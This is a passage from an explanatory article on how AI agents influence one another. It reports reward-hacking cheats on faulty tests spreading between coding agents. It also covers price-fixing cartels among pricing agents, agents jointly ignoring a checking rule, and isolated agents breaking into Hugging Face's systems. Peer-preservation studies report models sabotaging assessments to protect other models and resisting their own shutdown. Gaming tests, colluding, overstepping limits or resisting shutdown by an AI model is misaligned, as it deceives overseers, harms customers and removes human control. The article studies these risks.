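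The first teammate's code was useless for the second problem, so the agents must have carried over the approach. This is a stronger result than copying, but a narrow one, because the new problem was of the same kind, with another faulty test and the same rule. The result doesn't show that the agents would have become less honest in, for example, a negotiation or an answer to a person's question.

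Vaid then gave the second problem to a fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes. Of these fresh agents, 39% cheated when a cheat had been accepted on the first problem, and 32% cheated when none had. With 168 agents in each group, this 7-point gap could easily be chance, since the plausible range is about −3 to 17 points. The gap was 38 points when the same agent did both problems in a single conversation.

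Most of the effect therefore depended on the full transcript. An agent that continued in the same conversation could still read the teammate's cheat, the accepted label and its own submission for the first problem. That submission was probably also a cheat, since nearly all agents copied an accepted cheat. Models tend to imitate their own earlier replies, so some of the 70% may be agents repeating themselves rather than following a teammate.

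An experimenter could separate the effect of the agent's own example from that of its teammate's by replacing the agent's first submission with an honest one and keeping the rest of the transcript. If the rate on the second problem then fell to around 32%, the agent's own example would be the main cause. If it stayed near 70%, the main cause would be the teammate's example.

In the notes experiment, the notes these agents happened to write passed on little of the tendency. This doesn't prove that notes are harmless in general, because a note that recommended the cheat and mentioned that it had been accepted might have had a much larger effect.

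### Differences between models

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It probably could have cheated, because it evidently understood what was wrong with the test. Reading a cheat therefore does not always lead a chatbot to copy it, although Vaid tested only one Anthropic model.

Another study ranks the companies' models quite differently. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, first trained small open models until they cheated on programming tests. They then gave ten of such a model's passing submissions, all from other problems, to an agent as references for its own work. The second column of the table shows how often the agents' first submissions were cheats. In a second experiment, agents whose first submission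 had failed could try again after seeing the error messages, and the third column shows how many of those agents then cheated:

| Model | First submission | After an initial failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

On first submissions, Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of these models and GPT-5.5 the best. After an initial failure, the two were about level, given the variation between runs. The columns cover different sets of cases, because an agent that cheated successfully on its first submission never reached the second stage. But GPT-5.5 would have had a nearly perfect record if the test had stopped at the first submission.

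The three Claude Opus versions in the two studies ranged from never copying to copying most of the time. The tasks also differed. Hu and colleagues' problems could be solved honestly, and their agents saw a different kind of cheat. As with cooperation in games, knowing which company made a model does little to predict how it will behave on a particular test.

Cheating also spread in other ways in Hu and colleagues' experiments, including through a memory that two agents shared. In another test, a model trained to cheat wrote plans and an ordinary model, Llama 3.3 70B, turned them into code. When Llama had only the cheating model's code as a reference, it never cheated on its first submission and cheated in at most 1.3% of cases when it tried again after a failure. When it followed the cheating model's plans and both models could revise their work, it produced at least one cheat on 40.9% of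 problems. It produced none with an honest planner. Perhaps Llama rarely recognised the cheat in the other model's code but could carry it out when a plan described it in words.

### How far a cheat travels

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see whether cheating would spread from a single agent. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none.

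Factors other than neighbours also affected whether agents cheated. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty. The problem they worked on mattered even more. In the networks given a different problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated despite the planted cheater, so one exposure is not always enough to start an outbreak.

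Hu and colleagues offer a formula for when a cheat will spread. They studied chains in which each agent uses k passing submissions from the previous agent as references. Let x be the share of cheats among the passing submissions at one link of the chain. While x is small, the share at the next link is approximately

R × x, with R = kθ / u

Here θ is the probability that an agent cheats when exactly one of its references is a cheat, and u is the probability that it solves the problem honestly when none is. Cheating grows from link to link if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

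Suppose an agent reads five references and has a 10% chance of copying any one cheat it sees, so kθ = 0.5. On easy problems, which it solves honestly 80% of the time, R is about 0.6 and cheating fades. On hard problems, which it solves honestly 25% of the time, R is 2 and cheating doubles at each link. The agent's chance of copying a cheat it sees is the same in both cases, but it produces fewer honest solutions on hard problems, so cheats make up a larger share of what later agents read. Vaid's faulty test is the extreme case, since no honest solution could pass it.

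Real chains partly followed this pattern. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard problems, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one kind of cheat became more common. The agents' code comments also justified it more often and more persuasively as the chain went on, so later agents saw arguments for the cheat as well as examples of it.

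### Warnings and reviewers

Agents are open to influence from their teammates, which spreads cheating but also makes them respond to honest teammates. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents copied an unlabelled cheat. After an honest agent posted a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 18 did. A message from the cheater in favour of the cheat made no difference, and 53 of 84 agents copied it. In a team with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

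The effect of a warning depended heavily on its timing and placement. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled cheat. An honest agent's note inside the record, above its own code, had almost no effect, with 78 of 84 agents cheating, compared with 81 without the note. In the networks, warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

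Warnings may work against other kinds of influence too. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas and goals that spread from agent to agent through ordinary messages, and finds that they did not spread to agents given an explicit warning about self-propagating ideas.

Code review does not always stop agents from copying a cheat that stays visible. The AI reviewer in Vaid's study approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that software accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that researchers test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops the copying.

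Hu and colleagues found that asking agents to check whether their own code really solved the problem reduced cheating in every model tested, though most still cheated sometimes. Having a separate model review the code blocked most cheats before delivery, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the code had passed the automated tests. Even the reviewers that let almost no cheats through rejected some genuine solutions.

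## What remains after the conversation ends

Suppose ChatGPT and Claude are planning a garden, and ChatGPT proposes the word "kettle" for any decision that both must approve. Two turns later, Claude writes that the choice of fence is a kettle. Claude has picked up the word from ChatGPT, but whether it can still use the word tomorrow depends on what happens to the transcript.

If a program connected the two models and nobody saves the transcript, nothing remains. A new session starts with the same weights and an empty history. The implicit weight change that Dherin and colleagues describe disappears along with the text that caused it, and Claude will again take "kettle" to mean something that boils water. For the new meaning to last, software has to put it back into the context of a later session, or someone has to change a model's weights.

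### Stored notes

ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the newer version continually updates a broad summary of what seems relevant, while the older one keeps a list of separate items. Neither version retains every detail from past chats.

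Claude stores its memory as a set of topics and updates them during a chat, so a fact mentioned in one conversation is available in the next. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that memory is on by default for individual plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise plans. On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations.

Gemini users can enter facts in the settings or ask Gemini to remember something during a chat, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. Gemini can also refer to past chats.

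These features are mainly for remembering facts about the user, such as a job or a preferred writing style. Since Claude receives ChatGPT's messages as if the user had typed them, it might save a note that the user calls joint decisions "kettles", or save nothing if the word doesn't seem useful for later.

A note saved to memory affects only the account that holds it. The app adds the note to that user's context, but the model's weights stay the same, so other users' answers don't change. Deleting the note removes its effect, but deleting the conversation may not, because in both ChatGPT and Claude a note can remain after the chat it came from is deleted.

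Notes can also pass from one company's chatbot to another's. In *Make the switch*, Sanglaji (2026) announced a Gemini feature that gives users a prompt to paste into their old chatbot. The old chatbot summarizes what it has stored about them, and they paste the summary into Gemini, which saves it. Users can also upload their whole chat history. Gemini then has information that another chatbot selected and worded, but only for that user's account.

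### Training on transcripts

A company can change a model for all its users by training on their conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) set out when this may happen with chats from personal accounts:

| Company | When it may train on a chat | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on | Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, by default |
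| Anthropic | The user allows it or joins a testing programme, or a safety review flags the chat | Chats that the user deletes before training |
| Google | The setting "Keep activity" is on, or the user submits feedback on a chat | Temporary chats without feedback |

Anthropic uses flagged chats to improve how it detects violations of its rules, including by training models for its safety team. Google's notice also covers chat histories that users import from other companies' apps. If "Keep activity" is on, Google could therefore train Gemini on text that ChatGPT wrote.

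A company that has permission to train on a conversation won't necessarily train its next model to imitate it. Google's human reviewers, for example, rate some of Gemini's replies and suggest better ones, which the company then uses for training. A reviewer who saw "kettle" in a plan for a fence might well replace the word.

Any effect is also delayed, because a conversation can affect only models that the company trains and releases later. If the user allows their chats to be used for training, Anthropic may keep them for up to five years instead of 30 days. If the user withdraws that permission, Anthropic stops using the chats for future training but doesn't remove them from training runs in progress or from finished models.

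Even then, one conversation has little influence. In a simplified version of training, each of N conversations would change the weights in its own direction, gᵢ, and the program moves the weights θ by the average:

θ_new = θ + η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

η is a small number that sets the step size. If N is 10 million, the garden conversation has a ten-millionth of the influence on the result. Real training uses smaller batches, so the conversation would have a larger share of one step, but every other step would use other conversations, in which kettles are used to boil water.

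### How hard it is to write a fact into a model

A company could try to make a model learn faster by training it on a single new fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One method repeated the same statement in two formats, and the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

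After training on all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if it had learned from repeated statements, and 46% if it had learned from varied examples. When the researchers instead put a fact in the prompt, the original model gave an acceptable answer 91% of the time without further training, although they graded these answers more leniently.

Repetition also produced shallow knowledge. Immediately after training, the model could often state the fact but not use it. For instance, it might repeat that Zorvathine melts in the cold without concluding that a Zorvathine vessel can't hold liquid nitrogen.

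O'Neill and colleagues then looked for the cause of the forgetting. They taught the model one fact, followed by ten others, and varied the method for each part. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the first fact:

| First fact taught by | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

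How the model learned the first fact made no clear difference, but the later training made a large one. Carefully teaching the model the word "kettle" would therefore not protect that knowledge from whatever the company trained the model on next.

The model kept some trace of the facts it could no longer use. In 54 cases from the runs with repeated statements, it failed every question about a fact, but in a typical case the statement of that fact still kept 69% of its log-probability increase from training.

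Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tried something closer to learning during a conversation by adjusting part of a model's weights after every 128 tokens it read. On long books, this made several models 5–8% better at predicting the text that followed. But it didn't help them answer questions about passages no longer in their context, and Saka concludes that the models had adapted to style and vocabulary without storing the content. Commercial chatbots that changed their weights as they read might therefore pick up a partner's manner more easily than the facts it states.

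A model trained directly on the text of facts recalled 30% of them, compared with 80% when they were in its context, and its score on school mathematics problems fell by 36 to 38 points. Saka instead put a conclusion in the prompt, recorded the model's judgments on new cases, and trained the model to make the same judgments without the conclusion. Two models trained this way did about as well as they had with the conclusion in the prompt, and their mathematics scores didn't change.

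So a developer can make an effect of the context last after the conversation ends, at least for a single rule about sets of three numbers. Adding many lessons without losing the earlier ones is much harder. After O'Neill and colleagues used similar methods for their twenty facts, the models correctly answered only 13% to 31% of questions about the earlier facts.

### Learning from another company's chatbot

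Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is how one company's chatbot can learn from another's in a lasting way. The developer sends many prompts x to the teacher model, collects its answers y, and adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

The sum runs over all the examples, and L gets smaller as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Unlike a conversation, training the student to reduce L changes θ, so the effect remains when the teacher's text is gone.

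Companies often distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model is more controversial. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this with Claude. Anthropic alleges that they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions:

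| Laboratory | Alleged exchanges | Abilities it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive content |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, use of tools |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude in some prompts to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would make good training material. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

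Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, but it didn't publish the underlying records. It also has a commercial interest in the matter, and used the announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Even if the numbers of exchanges are right, they don't show how much the laboratories' models improved as a result.

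*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that many commentators were unsympathetic and pointed to Anthropic's own methods of collecting data. In 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This criticism questions whether Anthropic is entitled to complain but doesn't address whether the three laboratories did what it alleges.

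If the allegations are true, these models learned from Claude on a very large scale, but not by chatting with it. People designed prompts to draw out particular abilities, collected the answers and trained the models on them, and Claude learned nothing from the process.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also acquire traits that nobody can see in the teacher's answers. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. In their best-known experiment, the steps were:

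1. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4.1 to love owls.
2. This teacher wrote sequences of numbers.
3. Software removed any output that contained something other than numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences.
5. They asked the copy to name its favourite animal.

Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that the student of a teacher that preferred owls chose them more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher without that preference. Harmful traits also passed to students. In another experiment, a student recommended murder to a user who had had enough of their husband.

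#### Why a shared base model matters

An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows how numbers can transmit a preference for owls. Both weights start at 0. The numbers the model writes depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends only on b.

- Making the teacher love owls raises its b to 1. Its number output a + b is therefore 1 instead of 0.
- The student starts with a = 0 and b = 0, and trains to produce the same output of 1.
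- Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises them equally and stops at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5.

The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although it was trained only on numbers. In a model with a different internal arrangement, the numbers might depend on a and a third weight, c. Training on the same numbers would then raise a and c, and leave b at 0.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't make the student worse by the measure that the teacher's training improved. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' experiments as showing that a trait passed only between models that shared a base model or closely matched in behaviour.

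*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this in more detail. A trait often corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and pushing the activity in that direction brings out the trait. Pushing a model this way also made it better at predicting text from a teacher with the trait, most reliably when the text and the direction came from the same model. A student in training can therefore improve its predictions by moving in the teacher's direction, but the benefit is smaller if the teacher is a different model.

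#### Transfer between different models

Later experiments found that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small base models on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted the students that became more likely to name the animal than every comparison student, whose teachers had no such preference. The last column gives the median increase in the probability of the animal's name among those students, in percentage points:

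| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models occurred but was usually weak. For the Pythia models, which make up most of the table, the strongest transfer often followed long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

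Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that favoured cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student did so in a few per cent of its answers. The transfer of skills may also depend on a shared base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student became much better at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to general instructions. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family did not improve, scoring 9.5%.

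Tang and colleagues found much less difference between same-model and cross-model pairs in another form of distillation, where the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But the probabilities can reveal the trait directly, since a bear-loving teacher gives words about bears a higher probability even where they don't appear in the text. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers left animal names out of the calculation. A company that sees only a competitor's written answers can't use this method.

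Ordinary writing may carry traits between different companies' models better than numbers do. Draganov and colleagues found that preferences passed between model families through natural-language answers. However, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) notes that the answers still contained associations with the trait after filtering, so the student models may have learned partly from the meaning of the text.

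#### Paraphrases and related traits

Gisler and colleagues tried to rule out meaning as the cause. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it reword sentences about other subjects. They checked strictly that the meaning hadn't changed, then trained a fresh copy on 10,000 of the paraphrases. When the teacher was told to love dolphins, the copy's preference for them was 19.1 points higher than that of a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, but less than 4 for owls, elephants and wolves.

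The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, although the paraphrases it read were just as insulting. Reading or filtering training text therefore does not reliably catch a hidden trait, at least when the teacher and student are the same model.

Testing the student for the teacher's exact trait can also miss the effect. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) used teachers with a favourite colour, city or animal to train students. In 75% of cases, the student's preference for something else, often closely related to the teacher's favourite, increased more than its preference for the favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

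#### Chains of models

Companies increasingly train models on text from other models, which may have learned from model-written text too. To find out how long a trait can last in such a chain, Vo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy on number sequences it produced. They trained the next fresh copy on that copy's numbers, and so on for ten generations, in three separate chains. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers always mentioned owls. The first generation did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the untrained model never did in 300 answers.

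These figures probably overstate how well traits survive in general. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the number filter. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, so the filter left little to train on and the trait died out. Every generation also started from the same base model, which is when transfer is strongest.

The tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed the default system prompt, but their internal activity was still shifted from the base model's toward the teachers'. An ordinary test can therefore miss a trait if its instructions differ from those used in training.

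The chains and the paraphrase experiment matter most for a company that trains new models on the output of its own older ones. A student model from another company is more likely to learn what is visible in the teacher's answers.

### A test that an observer can run

Someone who believes that a chatbot has learned from its partner can check what kind of learning it was. The test needs something arbitrary that the chatbot couldn't have known, such as the new meaning of "kettle", and a question that doesn't give away the answer. "We need to pick a fence. Is that a kettle, and why?" would do. The observer should ask it before the conversation, to make sure that the chatbot can't already answer it, and then afterwards in four settings:

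1. **In the same session.** The transcript is still in the context.
2. **In a new session with memory off.** In ChatGPT, this means choosing "Unpersonalized" before starting a temporary chat. In Claude, the user can pause memory and turn off the search of past chats. Google lets users of Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature turn it off for a single chat, but this must be a new one, because Gemini can still use the earlier parts of an existing chat.
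3. **In a new session with memory on.** Memory must also have been on during the original conversation.
4. **From another account.** This should be an account that has never seen the word, with the same app and model version.

The pattern of correct answers indicates what remains:

| Same session | New, memory off | New, memory on | Another account | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
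| Yes | No | No | No | In-context adaptation, which ended with the session |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Stored notes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Saved text still reaches the session with memory off |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The knowledge is in the weights, or the chatbot guessed or looked it up |
| No | No | No | No | The chatbot never picked it up, or the text no longer fits in the context |

The result in the third row can't be lasting learning, because both accounts use the same weights. The fourth row doesn't prove lasting learning either. If the same model version couldn't answer before the conversation and another account gets the right answer an hour later, a lucky guess or a web search is far more likely than new training. To test for learning from transcripts, the observer would have to wait for a new model and keep the word off the internet until then.

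Replies vary at random, so each question needs several fresh sessions. If the test is whether the chatbot writes the row or the column first, it will be right half the time by chance, but ten correct answers out of ten would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries. A failure in the new sessions shows that the chatbot can't use the information there, but doesn't rule out a faint trace like those O'Neill and colleagues found.

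Asking a chatbot whether it has learned something is an unreliable way to find out. It is likely to write "I've learned so much from you" at the end of a friendly exchange, whether or not that is true. In Qian's debates, too, friendly words were poor evidence of a change. A chatbot may also deny that it can remember anything while the app is saving a note. The user can look for that note in the memory settings, but in ChatGPT its absence isn't conclusive, because the memory summary can leave out details that later replies draw on.

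## Why cooperation between AI systems matters for safety

Two chatbots can affect other people even if neither can recall the conversation. In a single session, two agents can settle on a price that their customers then pay, or approve a faulty program that somebody may run.

Whether cooperation between AI systems is good depends partly on how it affects people outside the conversation, which scores in a prisoner's dilemma don't measure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, systems with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for all of them. In collusion, systems cooperate against the people they serve or against the public. More cooperative models could reduce miscoordination and conflict but make collusion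 worse, so making models more cooperative doesn't necessarily make them safer.

### The case for cooperation

Agents that bargain for different people can both lose if they fail to agree. In the resource game described earlier, neither agent got anything if their combined orders exceeded the supply.

Cooperation matters more when a conflict could escalate. Suppose two countries let AI systems advise on whether to strike first in a crisis. A country that waits loses nothing if the other side also waits, and 100 units if the other side strikes. A country that strikes first loses 60 units either way. The expected loss from waiting is 100 times the probability that the other side strikes, so a system advises striking when it estimates that probability to be above 60%. Both sides can prefer peace and still go to war because each expects the other to strike.

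If the two systems could exchange believable assurances that lowered q from 70% to 30%, both would advise waiting. Hammond and colleagues list poor information about other agents and problems of commitment and trust among the factors that make such failures more likely. Dafoe and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2021 that machines must learn to find common ground.

Recent experiments show how badly agents can share resources even when nobody wants a conflict. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for merging code, patients seeking urgent appointments, and groups sharing a food order or booking. Either one agent, the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives average results as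 a percentage of the best possible:

| Setting | Claude Opus 5, coordinator | Claude Opus 5, team | Claude Sonnet 5, coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

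Selfishness explains little of the agents' poor cooperation. With the computing budget, many agents never did anything, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a high total score can hide poor treatment of individual users.

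Messages didn't always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that couldn't message each other succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for agents that could. Agents without messaging could still read shared patient notes, which may have been a better way to pass on information.

The remedies that worked were specific to each setting:

- With the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams with four or eight users then did better than the coordinator.
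- In the clinic, they told every agent not to fob urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose to 95.3%. This is above the coordinator's 84.3%, but the instructions were for the teams, and a coordinator might have improved with them too.
- In the food and booking tasks, the agent that placed the order often hadn't yet read the message containing the request. Software that blocked the order until it had read its messages rescued 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs, while simply running them again rescued 45.5%. Letting only a lead agent place the order rescued 47.4%, hardly more than running them again.

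A more cooperative disposition wouldn't have fixed an unread message.

### When customers pay for cooperation

Sellers are supposed to compete. Suppose two shops each pay 6 for an item, and 100 customers buy from whichever shop is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal:

| First shop's price | Second shop's price | First shop's profit | Second shop's profit | Customers pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
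| 10 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 10 | 300 | 0 | 900 |
| 9 | 9 | 150 | 150 | 900 |

For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 10 means cooperating. Two models that cooperate reliably would keep the price at 10, and the customers would pay 100 more than if the models competed.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the prompt substantially affected how high prices went. Fish and colleagues identify concern about price wars as one cause of the high prices, and they found similar results in auctions.

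Older pricing programs could also end up charging high prices. But *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that they often needed long training and that competitors might be able to exploit them. By contrast, a shop can have a language model set prices by giving it a few sentences of instructions.

Sellers can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents competing in a simulated market for several goods divided the market among themselves.

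If agents can talk, they may fix prices openly, as the two copies of GPT-4 did when they raised their prices towards 8. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer repeatedly used an optional chat channel to form cartels. One seller proposed that they all ask 63 in the next round and not undercut each other. The prompt didn't suggest this, but it made maximising profit each agent's only goal and described the agent as a pure execution algorithm. A prompt that also mentioned competition law might have led to different behaviour.

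All these markets were simulated, so the experiments don't show how much real customers lose. A clean test result is also hard to rely on, because small changes in wording can affect how models behave, and cooperation varies widely between versions of the same company's models. Regulators have a further problem when agents arrive at high prices without communicating, because competition law is mainly designed to deal with agreements.

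### Why checking depends on independence

Developers often have one AI system check another's work. How much this helps depends on how often the second system catches mistakes the first one missed.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases. Now suppose that in 5% of cases they accept everything together, perhaps because one persuades the other, and otherwise judge independently. They then miss

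5% + 95% × 1% = 5.95%

of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, about 60 get through instead of 10.

More reviewers barely help. If n reviewers each miss a share p of the faults when they judge independently, and all accept everything together in a share c of cases, the share that gets past them all is

c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

With p = 10%, this gives:

| Reviewers | Always independent (c = 0) | Accept everything together in 5% of cases |
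|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

The share of faults the group misses can never fall below 5%, however many reviewers the developer adds. Testing the reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem if they accept everything only when they work together. Each would miss 10% of faults alone, so the developer would wrongly expect the pair to miss 1%. A better test is to plant known faults and count how often the whole group misses them.

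Reviewers can also fail together without contact, especially if they are copies of one model. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) gave AI agents the same warning about what other drivers would do. The agents reacted alike and kept avoiding the emptier road. Of 240 people, 129 had an average travel time under 60 minutes, but no agent did.

Giving copies of a model different inputs can make them act less alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, and the group could complete eight jobs if at least six agents used one service and at least two used the other. Groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, even though agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases.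 Two copies reviewing code might likewise miss fewer of the same faults if each ran different tests, although these experiments didn't test code review.

Agents can also undermine a safeguard together. According to Rzeczpospolita, a Polish newspaper, pairs of agents in a 2026 experiment by researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech came to ignore a checking rule together in about 94% of task sequences. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test coordinated and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part.

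### Models that protect other models

A reviewer that tries to protect the model it is assessing isn't independent. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026), of UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested for this with tasks at a fictional AI company. One model had to assess another model's work or manage the files that contained the other model's weights. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The instructions didn't ask the first model to prevent this, but company files or saved notes described how well the two had worked together.

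In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that all seven models tested sometimes protected another AI model. The seven were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three Chinese models. The conference version of the study adds Claude Opus 4.5, with the same result.

How often the models protected others depended heavily on the scenario. In one scenario, Gemini 3 Flash acted in 99.7% of trials to protect a model with which it had a good record. In another, Gemini 3 Pro did so in up to 97%. All seven models also gave some protection to models with a bad record. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing tasks and calling the shutdown unethical. Gemini 3 Pro also resisted its own shutdown more often when another model was present, in 31% of trials compared with 1%.

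The 99.7% figure may no longer hold. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the main tests with five models. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged software, possibly because Google had updated the model.

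The experiment may have invited role-play. The word "peer" suggests a colleague, the materials give the pair a shared history with a trust score out of 10, and the peer's survival depends on the assessor. A language model continues the kind of text it is given, and in many stories that begin this way, one friend rescues the other. Potter and colleagues list role-play as a possible explanation, along with patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of harm and a genuine motive to preserve others.

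Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers traced models' self-protective behaviour in similar earlier experiments largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. The behaviour almost disappeared without that language. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Kahn that its prompts contained no such language, which answers the objection about stressing goals but not the one about the story.

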